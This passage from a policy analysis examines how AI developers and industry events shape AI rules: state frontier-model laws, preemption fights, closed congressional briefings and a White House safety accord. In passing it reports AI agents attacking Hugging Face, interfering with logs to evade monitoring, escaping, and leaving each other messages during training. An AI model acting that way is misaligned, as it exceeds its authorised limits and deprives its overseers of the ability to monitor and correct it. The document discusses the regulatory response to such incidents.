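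Nothing links the bill to a forum. The senators introduced it before Halifax and the Hudson conference took place. Banks had spoken at the Reagan Foundation earlier in the year, but the summary of his remarks on AI regulation covers export controls and the defence authorization act, not spies inside AI companies. He gave his reasons in a letter to the defence secretary and the White House budget director on 7 October, which IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* describes. He cited the January conviction of a former Google engineer for economic espionage that benefited businesses in China, and the agreements the Pentagon signed in May.

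The system of notices comes from an earlier bill, Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, which she introduced in June. The parts of the later bill whose origins are known therefore come from a criminal case, a set of contracts and this earlier bill. A private conversation at a conference could also have influenced it, but under the Chatham House Rule nobody outside would find out.

### Who sets the agenda

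Nearly 200 people protested outside the Halifax forum on 21 November. One speaker, kathrin winkler of Nova Scotia Voice of Women for Peace, told them that Canadian officials were inside with "shopping lists" for weapons tested in Ukraine and Gaza. Ajay Parasram, who teaches international development at Dalhousie University, called the forum "a big party for arms dealers". He objected even to the word "defence", because he thought it made permanent war seem manageable. The critics charge that the companies that profit from weapons decide what the guests discuss and how.

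Van Praagh replied that the guests hear from civil society leaders, experts and journalists as well as officials, and that some new ideas reach governments as a result. He said the forum tries to prepare governments for what is coming. He answered protesters who feared AI surveillance by pointing to London, which has many cameras but, he said, also has laws against using them to track citizens.

The 2025 agenda supports Van Praagh on most subjects. Campaigners, scholars and exiled politicians spoke about Ukraine, Syria and China, and the few company executives were usually outnumbered. On AI the critics have a stronger case. Zapolsky was the only listed speaker at the dinner on "The AI Fight for the Future", hosted by the director of a mine-clearance charity. The only speaker at the dinner on defending democracy in cyberspace came from Google. Both companies have since signed agreements with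 the Pentagon to supply AI for classified networks. The agenda included no independent tester of AI models. Inviting one would have answered much of the criticism with little effort.

Suppliers can also have closer ties to a forum's organizer. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the military, is a trustee of the Hudson Institute and spoke on a panel about AI on the battlefield at another of its conferences. The same panel included a national security adviser from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in defence technology. A supplier whose executive helps govern the organizer has more influence than one that only accepts an invitation, though this doesn't prove that Sankar or any other trustee picks the topics.

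The Canadian government, which sponsors the Halifax forum and whose defence minister opens it, was also the most important customer there. The forum's 2026 programme included a special session for defence industry leaders. Canada has pledged to spend five per cent of its national income on defence and related infrastructure by 2035, which would have given companies good reason to attend whatever was on the agenda.

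## Industry events and the drafting of state laws

The Halifax forum is by invitation, but anyone could buy a $245 ticket to "Broadband and AI in the Next Congress" in Washington on 1 December 2026. The programme included members of Congress and an OpenAI representative, in separate sessions. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had more effect on the law in Illinois, where they took part in negotiating a bill on frontier models in spring 2026.

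### "Broadband and AI in the Next Congress"

Broadband Breakfast, a telecommunications trade news outlet, organized the event at the National Press Club. The outlet's *Rep. Ted Lieu Joins 7-Member Congressional Lineup* (2026) lists the sponsors as Comcast, a broadband trade show and two telecommunications associations, INCOMPAS and NTCA. None of them develops frontier models. Comcast and INCOMPAS also had speakers on the panels, and two of the four panels dealt with construction permits and the electricity supply of data centres, which matter directly to companies that build networks.

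Six Democratic members of Congress and one Republican, Buddy Carter of Georgia, were due to speak. Democrats were about to take control of the House, so the five Democratic speakers who sat there would soon find it easier to advance their bills. Ted Lieu of California, the new chair of the House Democratic Caucus, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems.

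Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes a more radical plan from Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, that would require AI companies to hold federal charters and renew them every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. The government would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. This goes well beyond the licence Altman proposed in 2023, which an expert agency would have granted. A vote in Congress on each large company would be slow and could easily become a partisan fight.

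The members gave speeches or onstage interviews. None sat on a panel, according to the line-ups in Broadband Breakfast's *6 Members of Congress Set for 'Broadband and AI'* (2026), although two aides to Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, joined the panels on permits and data centres. OpenAI's representative therefore took questions from a journalist rather than a member of Congress, and Jayapal could present her charter without a developer on stage to object. They could have spoken privately, but there would be no record of it.

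### The panel on catastrophic risk

The first panel, "What Do We Have to Fear? AI and Catastrophic Risk", consisted of Caroline Zier of OpenAI, Rachel Appleton of Reflection AI, Elizabeth Chernow of Comcast and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (Keith, 2026) reports a warning that AI could make attacks on critical infrastructure faster and harder to defend against. Panellists urged developers and infrastructure operators to cooperate more.

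Nobody on the panel had much reason to oppose cooperation. Their earlier publications and their employers' policies show where they differed.

Chernow represented Comcast, which buys AI and has to defend a large network. According to an Anthropic case study cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Comcast's Elizabeth Chernow Presses for Published Rules* (2026), Comcast had used Anthropic's Mythos to check 258 business-critical systems and about 170 million lines of code, and found a critical login flaw before anyone exploited it. Chernow had co-written two papers on early access to models with hacking skills. She wanted published rules on which defenders get early access, and criteria for judging those skills drafted by NIST, the federal standards agency, because operators "should not have to rely on vendor claims alone".

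Comcast already had access, so it stood to gain less from such rules than a small utility would. The proposal does show how a customer can contribute to a discussion of security, by adding an operator's knowledge of how long repairs take to the developer's count of the flaws its model finds.

Appleton's employer builds open-weight models, but in November it limited its Laser hacking agent to users it had vetted. She had previously led federal affairs at Anthropic, where she argued for transparency laws, and had worked for the Justice Department and the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut State Senator, Reflection AI, Comcast and NARUC Chief* (2026). Zier had come to OpenAI from the Pentagon, and Bogen had led responsible AI strategy at Meta. Three of the four had therefore worked on more than one side of the debate. This helps people understand each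 other, but it also means that a small group supplies many of the arguments.

Bogen was the most sceptical about outside testing, a remedy that developers now favour. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), she argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". If a tester finds a dangerous fault, somebody still needs the power to make the company fix it. She had also called technical kill switches redundant in a November paper. Broadband Breakfast reported that OpenAI had told California's governor two weeks earlier that it backed a requirement for "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits. California's attorney general sued the company over its testing practices on 16 November, a suit OpenAI called unfair.

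Congressional staff, who write much of the legislation, go to these events too. The day after the panel, Moira Bergin, the Democrats' staff director on the House cybersecurity subcommittee, spoke at a Washington law firm at an event sponsored by a technology trade group and the security company Abnormal AI. MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* reports her view that recent outages at airlines, banks and Microsoft had made the public very aware of the threat from AI, and that members of Congress felt pressure to respond whatever the cause. The transportation secretary told senators the same day that a badly configured router had stopped the flights. Public alarm can therefore help an AI security bill even when AI did not cause the failure.

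### Canada's ALL IN

ALL IN took place in Montréal on 16 and 17 September 2026. Its organizers call it Canada's largest AI and technology event, and it has close ties to the federal government. Scale AI, one of the "global innovation clusters" that Ottawa funds, co-presented ALL IN's smaller Toronto event in May. (It is unrelated to the American company of the same name that attended the 2023 Senate forum.) ALL IN (2026) reports that half of the Toronto audience was companies that sell AI and half was companies that adopt it. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, added a statement calling Canada "already a global leader in AI". He is also the minister for economic development in southern Ontario, so promoting AI companies is part of his job.

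Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, shared a panel with government representatives in Montréal. *AI companies need to show their work* (Kervin, 2026) reports that he disputed predictions of doom and gave his co-panellists three things to do about AI. Gomez could set tasks for the government, and no committee was there to test what he said about risk. At a hearing, by contrast, lawmakers set the questions and the developer has to answer.

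Gomez had a commercial reason to calm people down, since Cohere sells AI to businesses, but his view was still useful to hear. Amodei had called for a slower pace four days before the conference opened, and Altman and Musk had agreed. An official who followed only those three might have thought all developers were alarmed.

Shafaq News' *Tech leaders debate AI safety and regulation* reports on a panel in Washington the same month, where Mattie Zazueta of OpenAI said the company's officials had been talking to lawmakers about a national framework for AI safety. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, was also on the panel and objected to relying on evaluators that companies fund. He wanted a regulator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board to examine advanced systems before deployment. That board investigates crashes and makes recommendations but cannot ground an aircraft,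 so it is a better model for investigating incidents like the July attack than for deciding whether a company may release an AI system.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers also have their own permanent body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, two months after Altman first testified to the Senate, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum is a non-profit funded by its member companies. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to the House cybersecurity subcommittee in June 2026.

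In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities in models, threats from people who try to misuse them, and worrying capabilities. Rivals have good reason to share this information, because a trick that gets round one company's safeguards often works on another's, and a hostile group that loses its account with one developer can open one elsewhere.

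The Forum gives policymakers technical papers on subjects such as testing for dangerous capabilities and writing a safety framework, a developer's plan for managing severe risks. It also gives them one witness who can explain common practice, but they have no right to see the warnings that members exchange. Because competing companies fund the Forum, it cannot easily criticize one of them in public, so a committee that wants to know why a particular company's agents escaped needs a witness from that company.

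The Forum's papers may matter more than its testimony because the new state laws require developers to explain how they apply industry standards. If the Forum's recommendations become those standards, the companies will have written some of the standards they must report on.

### Three similar laws

California passed the first of these laws, SB 53, in 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act at the end of that year. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, with Anthropic's representatives present. NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) compares the three laws. In *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, the pseudonymous writer lockestep1776 complains about the different reporting deadlines in California and New York.

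| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Main target | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models above a very high computing threshold | Essentially the same | Essentially the same |
| Published plan for catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
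| Independent audit | None | One, when a developer first becomes large enough | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois shortens its deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as California already did. California also protects whistleblowers, and New York is creating an oversight office in its financial services department.

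The three laws mostly require developers to write down how they will handle catastrophic risk, follow that plan and report failures. None requires them to get permission before releasing a model. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause property damage above a set amount.

California's law was the only one in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It makes a loss of control reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, but the attack caused neither. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents' interference with logs might have met that test, but a company lawyer could have argued otherwise. A short reporting deadline would not have helped if the incident fell outside the definition.

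The Illinois audits are also limited in scope. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a non-profit that helped shape the bill, told NPR Illinois that the auditor confirms whether a company has followed its own plan. A company could follow its plan fully and still release something dangerous.

### How the bills changed

Journalist Rebecca Kern told Broadband Breakfast that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed. Such involvement can make a law more workable, because legislators may not know what an auditor can check or how quickly a developer can establish what an agent did. It can also weaken a law, because a company that helps write its own duties has an incentive to make them easy. Comparing successive versions of a bill is one way to see which happened.

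The amendments in Illinois mostly support the first view. The bill's sponsors announced it on 13 May, and eight days later the Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, initially saw nothing in the text to stop his "next-door neighbor" from serving as an auditor. The amendments drew on requests from Anthropic, Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). They defined who may carry out an audit, what it must include and how to protect a developer's trade secrets. They also added requirements for the published plan and made large developers pay fees towards the cost of administering the law.

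Two other changes clearly helped the companies. Legislators delayed the law's start from 2027 to 2028 and specified that it gives private citizens no right to sue, which leaves enforcement to the attorney general. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* connects the requests from Anthropic and the others with the rules on audits and trade secrets, but lists the delay and the bar on lawsuits separately. It therefore does not show that Anthropic secured either of those concessions.

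The bill kept the annual audit, although much of the industry disliked it. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, thought audits would use up money that small firms need. The $500 million threshold exempts most start-ups for now, but he argued that successful AI companies would soon pass it and that firms adapting other companies' models might also fall under the definition. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout. Google, Meta and xAI did not answer requests for comment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026).

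An earlier version of California's SB 53 included yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before passing the bill. Illinois revived the idea with the support of two leading developers. Developers' participation therefore does not always lead to weaker duties.

New York's bill was weakened more. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. At the end of the year, Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed on a version that dropped the ban, cut the fines by 90% and closely followed California's text. The industry had lobbied hard, but this does not establish what OpenAI or Anthropic asked for.

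The revisions suggest that the companies could accept disclosure and even audits, while powers to block a release or to sue were dropped. This evidence is limited because the Illinois sponsors started from the California and New York laws, so their first draft already contained the results of earlier bargaining. Anything a company had persuaded drafters to leave out before 13 May would also not appear as an amendment.

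CDT's September paper, which Bogen co-wrote, warned of "regulatory moats", rules that only established companies can afford to follow. Marcus had warned of them in 2023. The paper also pointed out that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophe and may miss harms to civil rights. Separate research examines the larger question of whether an industry can capture its regulator this way. The start-ups' complaint in Illinois fits the warning about moats, but safety advocates demanded audits too, not only OpenAI and Anthropic.

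### Matching state laws as a national standard

OpenAI had long said it preferred federal rules. In April 2026, a month before the sponsors announced SB 315, Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told an Illinois Senate committee that the company also saw a role for the states. She said matching frameworks in Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction of travel". In July Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called this approach "reverse federalism".

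The plan works because developers offer much the same model everywhere. Lawmakers in Illinois estimated that the three states hold about 20% of the country's population but 40% of its AI market. A developer will not give up that market, and it costs little to apply the same safety plan in the other 47 states. Kern thought companies would resist a federal bill less if it were based on these laws, since they had already helped write the requirements.

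Meanwhile OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that wants federal law to override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, compares the two efforts. They may conflict less than they seem to, because matching state laws would give the company one standard until Congress acts, and a federal override could then stop any state from going further. But a state legislator negotiating with OpenAI would have reason to ask whether the company would defend the finished law in Washington.

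Jon Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the Illinois law a positive development but a low baseline. He worried that modest standards would "get locked in as the long-term norm". That risk is serious if the three states have to change their laws together. Kudon had already objected that the Illinois audits broke with the idea of a shared framework, so people can use the goal of agreement between states to argue against improving any one state's law.

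### The fight over preemption

The last panel on 1 December discussed preemption. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports the positions of Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center.

Schruers wanted companies to be able to follow one standard in all 50 states. He gave the example of laws that require a service to check users' ages while restricting the personal data it could use to do so. Such rules can conflict, but the differences between the frontier laws are easier to manage, because a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours has also met California's 15-day deadline.

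The writer lockestep1776 has a better argument for a federal standard on these particular laws. A company trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so a state that regulates training regulates it for the whole country. New York's 72-hour rule would then apply to a company in California, where residents can't vote for New York's legislators. The argument is about who should decide, so it applies even if compliance is cheap.

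Supporters of preemption also cite the number of state bills. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, counted about 1,200 in 2026. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* bases the opposing case on the bills that become law. Of 1,136 bills in 2025, 136 passed, and only 26 of those regulated private companies' use or development of AI.

Fiefia thought the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. He objected to the federal proposal's three-year bar on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The speed of events in 2026 supports his objection. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and a bar beginning that month would have stopped states from responding to the attack until 2029.

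Attempts to override state laws have so far had little success in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today* explains that executive orders cannot override state law by themselves. They can still put pressure on states, however. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a much weaker one in May 2026, after xAI sued and the Justice Department joined the case, but before any court had ruled.

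The FRONTIER Act would preempt less than the ten-year ban. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Those are the subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still make rules for companies that use AI, for the protection of minors and for their own purchasing.

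On 19 November Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, instead proposed a federal minimum that would let stricter state laws stand. Butler similarly said at the event that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave courts to settle direct conflicts. A minimum would preserve the Illinois audits but would not provide the uniformity that makes a federal law attractive to Schruers's members.

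The two parties were far apart on federal preemption of state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) quotes Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, predicting that House Democrats would refuse broad preemption and that Trump was unlikely to sign a bill without it. Evan Swarztrauber, a former adviser at the same agency, thought a deal limited to safety testing might be possible. None of the three panellists on 1 December expected a comprehensive federal law soon. Fiefia planned to bring back his Utah bill, which would require AI companies to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems.

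## Closed briefings and the White House accord

The panellists on preemption spoke on a public stage, so reporters could quote them. But when Geoffrey Hinton briefed members of Congress on the dangers of AI on 16 September 2026, the session was closed and reporters had to wait until he came out. Thirteen days later, six companies publicly signed a one-page accord at the White House after private negotiations.

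### What Hinton told members of Congress

Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto whose work on neural networks underlies current AI. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks and shared the Nobel Prize in physics in 2024. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, hosted him. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reported before the event that Sanders wanted to discuss the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) named two other speakers: Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outsiders who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

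Sanders invited both parties, but nearly everyone who came was a Democrat. John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), a South Korean report that draws on NBC News.

Nobody kept minutes or testified under oath, as HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) points out, so the public has only what participants told reporters. Reports differ on where Hinton made his most quoted remark, that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to create safeguards. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) places it in the briefing, while SBS and HuffPost Greece report that he said it to reporters afterwards. The difference is harmless here because Hinton was happy to be quoted, but it would matter if someone later needed to check whether a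 witness had told lawmakers one thing and the press another.

Hinton also told reporters that AI had begun to design better AI and that developers needed to slow down. He called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl". The attack hurt nobody, so the comparison is strained if he meant the damage. It fits better if he meant that the operators did not understand what was happening in their own systems. Elizabeth Warren thought only minutes were left to gain meaningful control over agents. Kennedy said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior species deserved a serious response, but that Congress was not ready to look for a global solution.

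The same day, Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in advanced models and leave the developer in charge of using it. He needed unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

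The briefing mostly reached people who were already worried. Kennedy already had his bill, so the briefing cannot have inspired it. Paul, whose objection stopped the bill, did not attend.

The senators with more power over the calendar were holding separate private talks, with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Ted Cruz negotiating with the Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Maria Cantwell. Cruz said that week that he hoped his committee could vote on a bill about catastrophic risk, though he was unsure of a bipartisan deal. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on the morning of 29 September that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. The accord came later that day, so it did not cause the stall, but it gave the administration an agreement to cite while Congress had none.

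### Voluntary testing under the June order

President Trump had already created one voluntary scheme through Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. The order asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for a month before release. It also sets up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists the order's broader aims, including securing government and private computer systems and protecting American AI from theft.

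PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares the scheme with the Biden order that Trump revoked in January 2025. Biden required developers to report their test results, while under Trump's order the government asks for the model itself, which is more useful because officials can find things the developer missed. But a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

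Politico had published an earlier draft with a 90-day review period on 22 May. Trump was due to sign it that month but delayed after objections from the industry and David Sacks. The final version cut the review period to 30 days. Defense One's headline, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), reflects the change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026), and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed it with reservations.

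The companies had a reasonable case, because developers now release models so often that a three-month wait could take up much of a model's commercial life. A month is probably enough for automated hacking tests but tight for experiments on whether a model helps people with laboratory work, which need volunteers and time. The public can weigh this trade-off only because someone leaked the draft.

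### Private talks after the July attack

After the Hugging Face attack, the administration also worked with companies on safety measures that it kept secret. Tucker reported on 5 August that lawmakers had complained that its strategy was "ad-hoc". Technology companies were meanwhile pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts, so they were discussing safety with an important customer.

The government's treatment of Anthropic supports the complaint. The Commerce Department disagreed with the company about the security of its Mythos and Fable models, and the government placed export controls on its most advanced models. Over the summer, Anthropic's Tom Brown negotiated with officials and got the controls lifted, according to The Straits Times. The Pentagon kept its blacklisting in place. An outsider cannot tell from this whether Anthropic fixed a security problem or persuaded one department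 that there wasn't one.

Some improvisation was sensible in July, when officials needed to act within days and had no law to apply, but it is harder to defend two months later. By mid-September, officials' motives had also become more mixed. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was eager to counter negative messages about AI before the midterm elections. He was one of the officials who met Brown that week to discuss safety.

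Chris Lehane of OpenAI said on 15 September that his company had also been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Competitors who agree in private on how fast to develop their products risk violating antitrust law, which is one reason companies might want the government to take part in such talks.

### The four promises in the accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most frontier models run on. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the earlier commitments of 2023 and 2024, did not sign. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

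The companies promised four "layers of controls and audits", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for hacking, biological and chemical threats. They also agreed to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This plainly responds to the summer's incidents. Unlike the June order, the accord covers training, the stage at which OpenAI's agents first left each other messages in May.

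Each company will also have an internal team to check that the controls work and ensure that any faults are fixed. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before the first break-ins and that executives had dismissed them (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If that is right, OpenAI's main problem was not a shortage of people to notice faults.

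The promise of an independent board committee partly addresses this. The committee will receive reports from the internal team and from outside, and make sure the company deals with the findings. Directors, unlike safety staff, can overrule a chief executive. But they owe their duties to the company rather than to the public, and at Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect them.

Finally, each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", so it could keep its promise by hiring either. An auditor may only check that the company followed its own procedures, as under the Illinois law, whereas an evaluator would normally test the model or its safeguards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor or evaluator and agree the terms with them.

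The signatories did not promise to publish the audits, show them to the government or report incidents, and they set no dates or penalties. They agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Because of that sentence, Amodei could call the accord only "a start", while Sacks could celebrate companies "accepting responsibility" without a law.

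### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The voluntary commitments that the Biden administration secured from AI companies also grew out of private meetings. In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the White House later held a meeting on cybersecurity threats at the companies' request, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Seven companies signed in July and eight more, including Nvidia, in September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

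| Subject | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests before release | Risk assessment throughout a model's life, including before training | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Outside checks | Independent experts do some of the testing | Companies consider outside evaluations as appropriate | An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
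| Theft of weights | Protection of unreleased weights, including against insiders | The same, as part of a plan for severe risks | No specific promise |
| When to stop | No promise | No development or deployment if risks would exceed the company's own limits | No promise, but companies must fix faults |
| Responsibility inside the company | No specific promise | Clear roles and enough resources | An internal team and an independent board committee |
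| Publication | Reports on abilities, limits and suitable uses | A published safety framework, with exceptions for sensitive facts | No promise |
| Sharing information | With companies, governments, researchers and civil society | More detail for trusted bodies, including home governments | Regular meetings of the signatories |

The accord is stronger than earlier commitments on who must act inside each company, and its promise of an audit of the controls is firmer than a promise to consider outside evaluations. But the public gets less from it, because under the earlier commitments an outsider could at least look for a document and complain if it was missing. The companies also left out the Seoul promise to stop, after two of them had paused training that summer.

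The evidence on how well companies kept their earlier promises is mixed. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share warnings fulfilled part of the 2023 promise on information sharing. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what each had disclosed about the 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on that measure. Outsiders therefore could not verify the promise that mattered most for preventing theft. The zeros don't prove that the weights were unprotected, because a company with excellent but undisclosed security would also have scored zero.

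Most of the leading Western signatories of the Seoul commitments published the safety frameworks they had promised, although xAI had only a draft ready by the February 2025 deadline. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of the safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

The promise to stop is the hardest to judge, because nobody outside the companies had agreed in advance what would count as breaking it. Meta and OpenAI wrote versions of it into their own policies in 2025, and Anthropic had made a similar pledge in 2023. Bernie Sanders's Senate office accuses all three of failing to take meaningful steps to honour it. That is too harsh on OpenAI and Anthropic, which both paused some training in 2026. OpenAI also gave up a planned release.

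### Who oversees the accord

The signatories of the accord mostly oversee themselves through their boards. On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the force will consult companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027. The force can ask companies what they have done, but the accord gives it no power to make them answer.

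Officials met representatives of all six companies on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, and the White House then announced the first dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. By then they will also announce how they plan to introduce their controls. They committed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

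The dates improve on the original text because anyone will be able to ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor. But their order is odd, since auditors could start work a month before the company has minimum standards to audit, and a board committee could meet on compliance before those standards have been in place for a day. In early December no deadline had passed, so it was too soon to say whether the companies would meet them.

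Those at the December meeting also repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This is reassuring if it is right, because cryptography protects bank payments and private messages, but the announcement left the public to take it on trust.

### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed public account of how a model can guide someone through making a pathogen, or of an unrepaired software flaw, could help an attacker. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in weapons defence that no company can replicate. A developer may need that intelligence to know which foreign service is trying to steal its model weights, and can receive it only in a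 closed briefing. Executives may also admit mistakes more readily in private, particularly when their company is being sued.

These reasons don't fit Hinton's briefing well. He repeated his warning to reporters the same evening, and METR had published the findings of Cotra's investigation three weeks earlier. Sanders, in the minority, could not call an official hearing, but he could have let the press in. The day before, he had spoken at a public gathering on AI in Washington, where Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, shared his concerns. Closing the briefing might have encouraged sceptical Republicans to come and ask basic questions, but only Kennedy did.

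The White House had a better case for negotiating the accord in private, because it was dealing with six competitors, one of which was suing the Pentagon. But this doesn't justify keeping the results private. A company can name its auditor, describe the scope of the audit and publish the conclusion without exposing how its security works, much as listed companies publish their financial auditors' opinions without revealing trade secrets.

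Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy object to closed meetings more generally. In 2023 they asked Chuck Schumer to open his AI forums and publish the material from his briefings. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they point out that even the 9/11 Commission, which dealt with national security throughout, held public hearings. They argue that AI bills failed partly because Schumer's secrecy left the press and the public with too little understanding of the proposals or the need to act.

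Their own figures cast doubt on this. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, yet Congress passed no law on frontier models. Public concern may be necessary for legislation, but it was not enough. Their case is stronger on accountability, since Altman's reversal on licensing is visible only because he testified in public both times.

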